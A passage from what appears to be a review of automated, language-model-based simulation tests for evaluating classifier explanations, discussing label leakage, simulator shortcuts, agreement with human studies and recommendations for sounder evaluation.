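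This differs from the leakage that Hase, Zhang and colleagues measured. In ConSim, the meaning of the labels leaks, which helps the simulators with every test case. The simulators never see an explanation of a test case, so no explanation gives away its output. Sorting explanations by whether they reveal a single output would therefore not detect this leakage.

The result also limits what one can conclude from the small gains with visible names. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that simulators ignore explanations, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. The experiment with hidden names shows that simulators do use explanations when they need the information and can't get it more easily elsewhere. A check like the one in ALMANACS would help separate the two possibilities. Researchers could train a classifier with a known, unexpected bias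 and test whether a true description of that bias raised the simulators' scores.

Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes in the test. If 80% of the test outputs were mistakes, a simulator that always gave the true answer would score only 20%.
- Include a deliberately leaky explanation, such as classes-as-concepts, and distrust any ranking that puts it first.
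- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Use enough random samples for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Use new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

The last recommendation may matter most, because it removes the motive for the shortcut. The first recommendation would help less if simulators and classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so a control without explanations would still be needed.

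These simulators were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, and Poché and colleagues caution that larger or better models might behave differently. A stronger model might rely less on its own judgment and more on the evidence about the classifier, but it would also be better at solving the task. Most of the datasets were well known and probably in the simulators' training data, which would have made it easier for them to take the shortcut of solving the task themselves.

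### What the reports of agreement rest on

The best argument for automation is that people can't do all of the work. A study with people typically compares a handful of explanation methods, often chosen because they are popular. Developers tuning a method's settings need hundreds of comparisons, and automated tools can explain so many parts of a model that no one could read all the explanations. Human studies also have flaws, including small samples and sensitivity to superficial details of presentation. Poché and colleagues see their scores as an approximation that may justify human studies, not as a replacement for them.

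That argument depends on automated results agreeing with human results, and papers that report agreement often mean different things by it. The consistency in ConSim is mainly between simulators. In the follow-up, three of the four simulators also made the same prediction about 85% of the time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one simulator, but simulators that all take the same shortcut would also agree with one another. For agreement with people, Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by De Bona and colleagues, which found that conclusions from language models tended to correlate with those from human studies.

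The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares three ways of highlighting a text classifier's input: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking task, for example, a pair might link a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence. For each type of highlight, Sun trains an agent to imitate the classifier with the highlights added to the text, and compares it with an agent trained without them. Pairs of phrases helped the agents most.

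Sun treats these scores as an approximation of how useful the explanations would be to people, reasoning that a 2022 study by Pruthi and colleagues had established a correlation between the two. But a correlation found for one set of explanations and tasks may not hold for another. Sun's agents have the same architecture as the classifier they imitate, so they may pick up on patterns that suit that architecture and that people wouldn't notice. The thesis includes a user study, but it concerns written explanations in fact-checking, so it can't confirm the ranking of the highlights.

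The agents also received highlights for the test cases. Sun reasons that highlights can't leak the output because, unlike written explanations, they add nothing to the input. But the choice of which words to highlight can reveal the output. Jacovi and Goldberg found that a program could partly recover a classifier's answers from the positions of the selected words. An agent trained on thousands of examples could learn such a pattern, while a person probably wouldn't notice it.

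Direct comparisons of language models with people are less common, and their results are mixed. SimEvals agreed with people when the differences were large. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4's results on ALMANACS were broadly consistent with human predictions, but the two differed enough that they recommend using the benchmark alongside human studies.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* provides the least favourable evidence. In it, people and language models predicted GPT-4's answers to the same follow-up questions. Before seeing an explanation, the language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as people 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After both saw the explanation, agreement was 59.1%. If people and the language model had drawn the same conclusions from the explanations, their predictions should have moved closer together. The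 language models also gained far more from the explanations than people did, although the models' figures cover a larger set of explanations.

A simulator could disagree with people on single questions and still agree with them about which explanations are best. For example, it could be much more accurate than people but rank explanations in the same order, which is all a screening method needs. However, agreement on rankings doesn't justify using a simulator's accuracy as an estimate of human accuracy.

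### What an automated score measures

An automated simulation score measures how much better one program predicts a model's outputs when it has an explanation. It is therefore a functionally-grounded measure, as Sun acknowledges, even though the test is set up like a human experiment. The score depends on the information the program already has and on what it can infer from the explanation, and people differ from programs in both respects.

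A language model that already knows more than the intended readers may gain less from an explanation than they would. This is why the stronger model in Hong and Roth's study gained less than the weaker one. A loan applicant could still learn a lot from an explanation that doesn't help a strong model.

If the program can use information that people can't, its gain may overestimate theirs. Mills and colleagues point out that an explanation could be a copy of the model's weights, which would allow perfect prediction without understanding. A language model can't do much with billions of weights, but it can consult all 20 annotated examples for each prediction, while Hase and Bansal's students had to rely on memory in the forward test. An automated score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much people would gain.

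If a language model predicts another model's outputs much better with one explanation than with a second, and does not do as well with an explanation that deliberately leaks those outputs, the better explanation probably contains more usable information about the model being explained, which is a good reason to test it on people first. If none of the explanations being tested helps a simulator that has shown it can use a true explanation, they probably add little to the information that simulator already had.

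Small gains are less useful, even when they are statistically significant. The number of people needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* calculated that 50 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points, so detecting a gain of two points would require more than 900 per group. Automated tests can easily find gains that small, but hardly anyone could check whether they hold for people, and they would rarely matter to a reader.

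To support the stronger claim that people understand an explanation, researchers would have to give people and simulators the same explanations and test cases, then compare how much the explanations help each group. They should include leaky explanations and false but plausible ones, because people and simulators are most likely to respond differently to these. The result would apply only to similar tasks and readers, so researchers who validated a simulator against computer science students could not use it to predict what loan applicants would understand.
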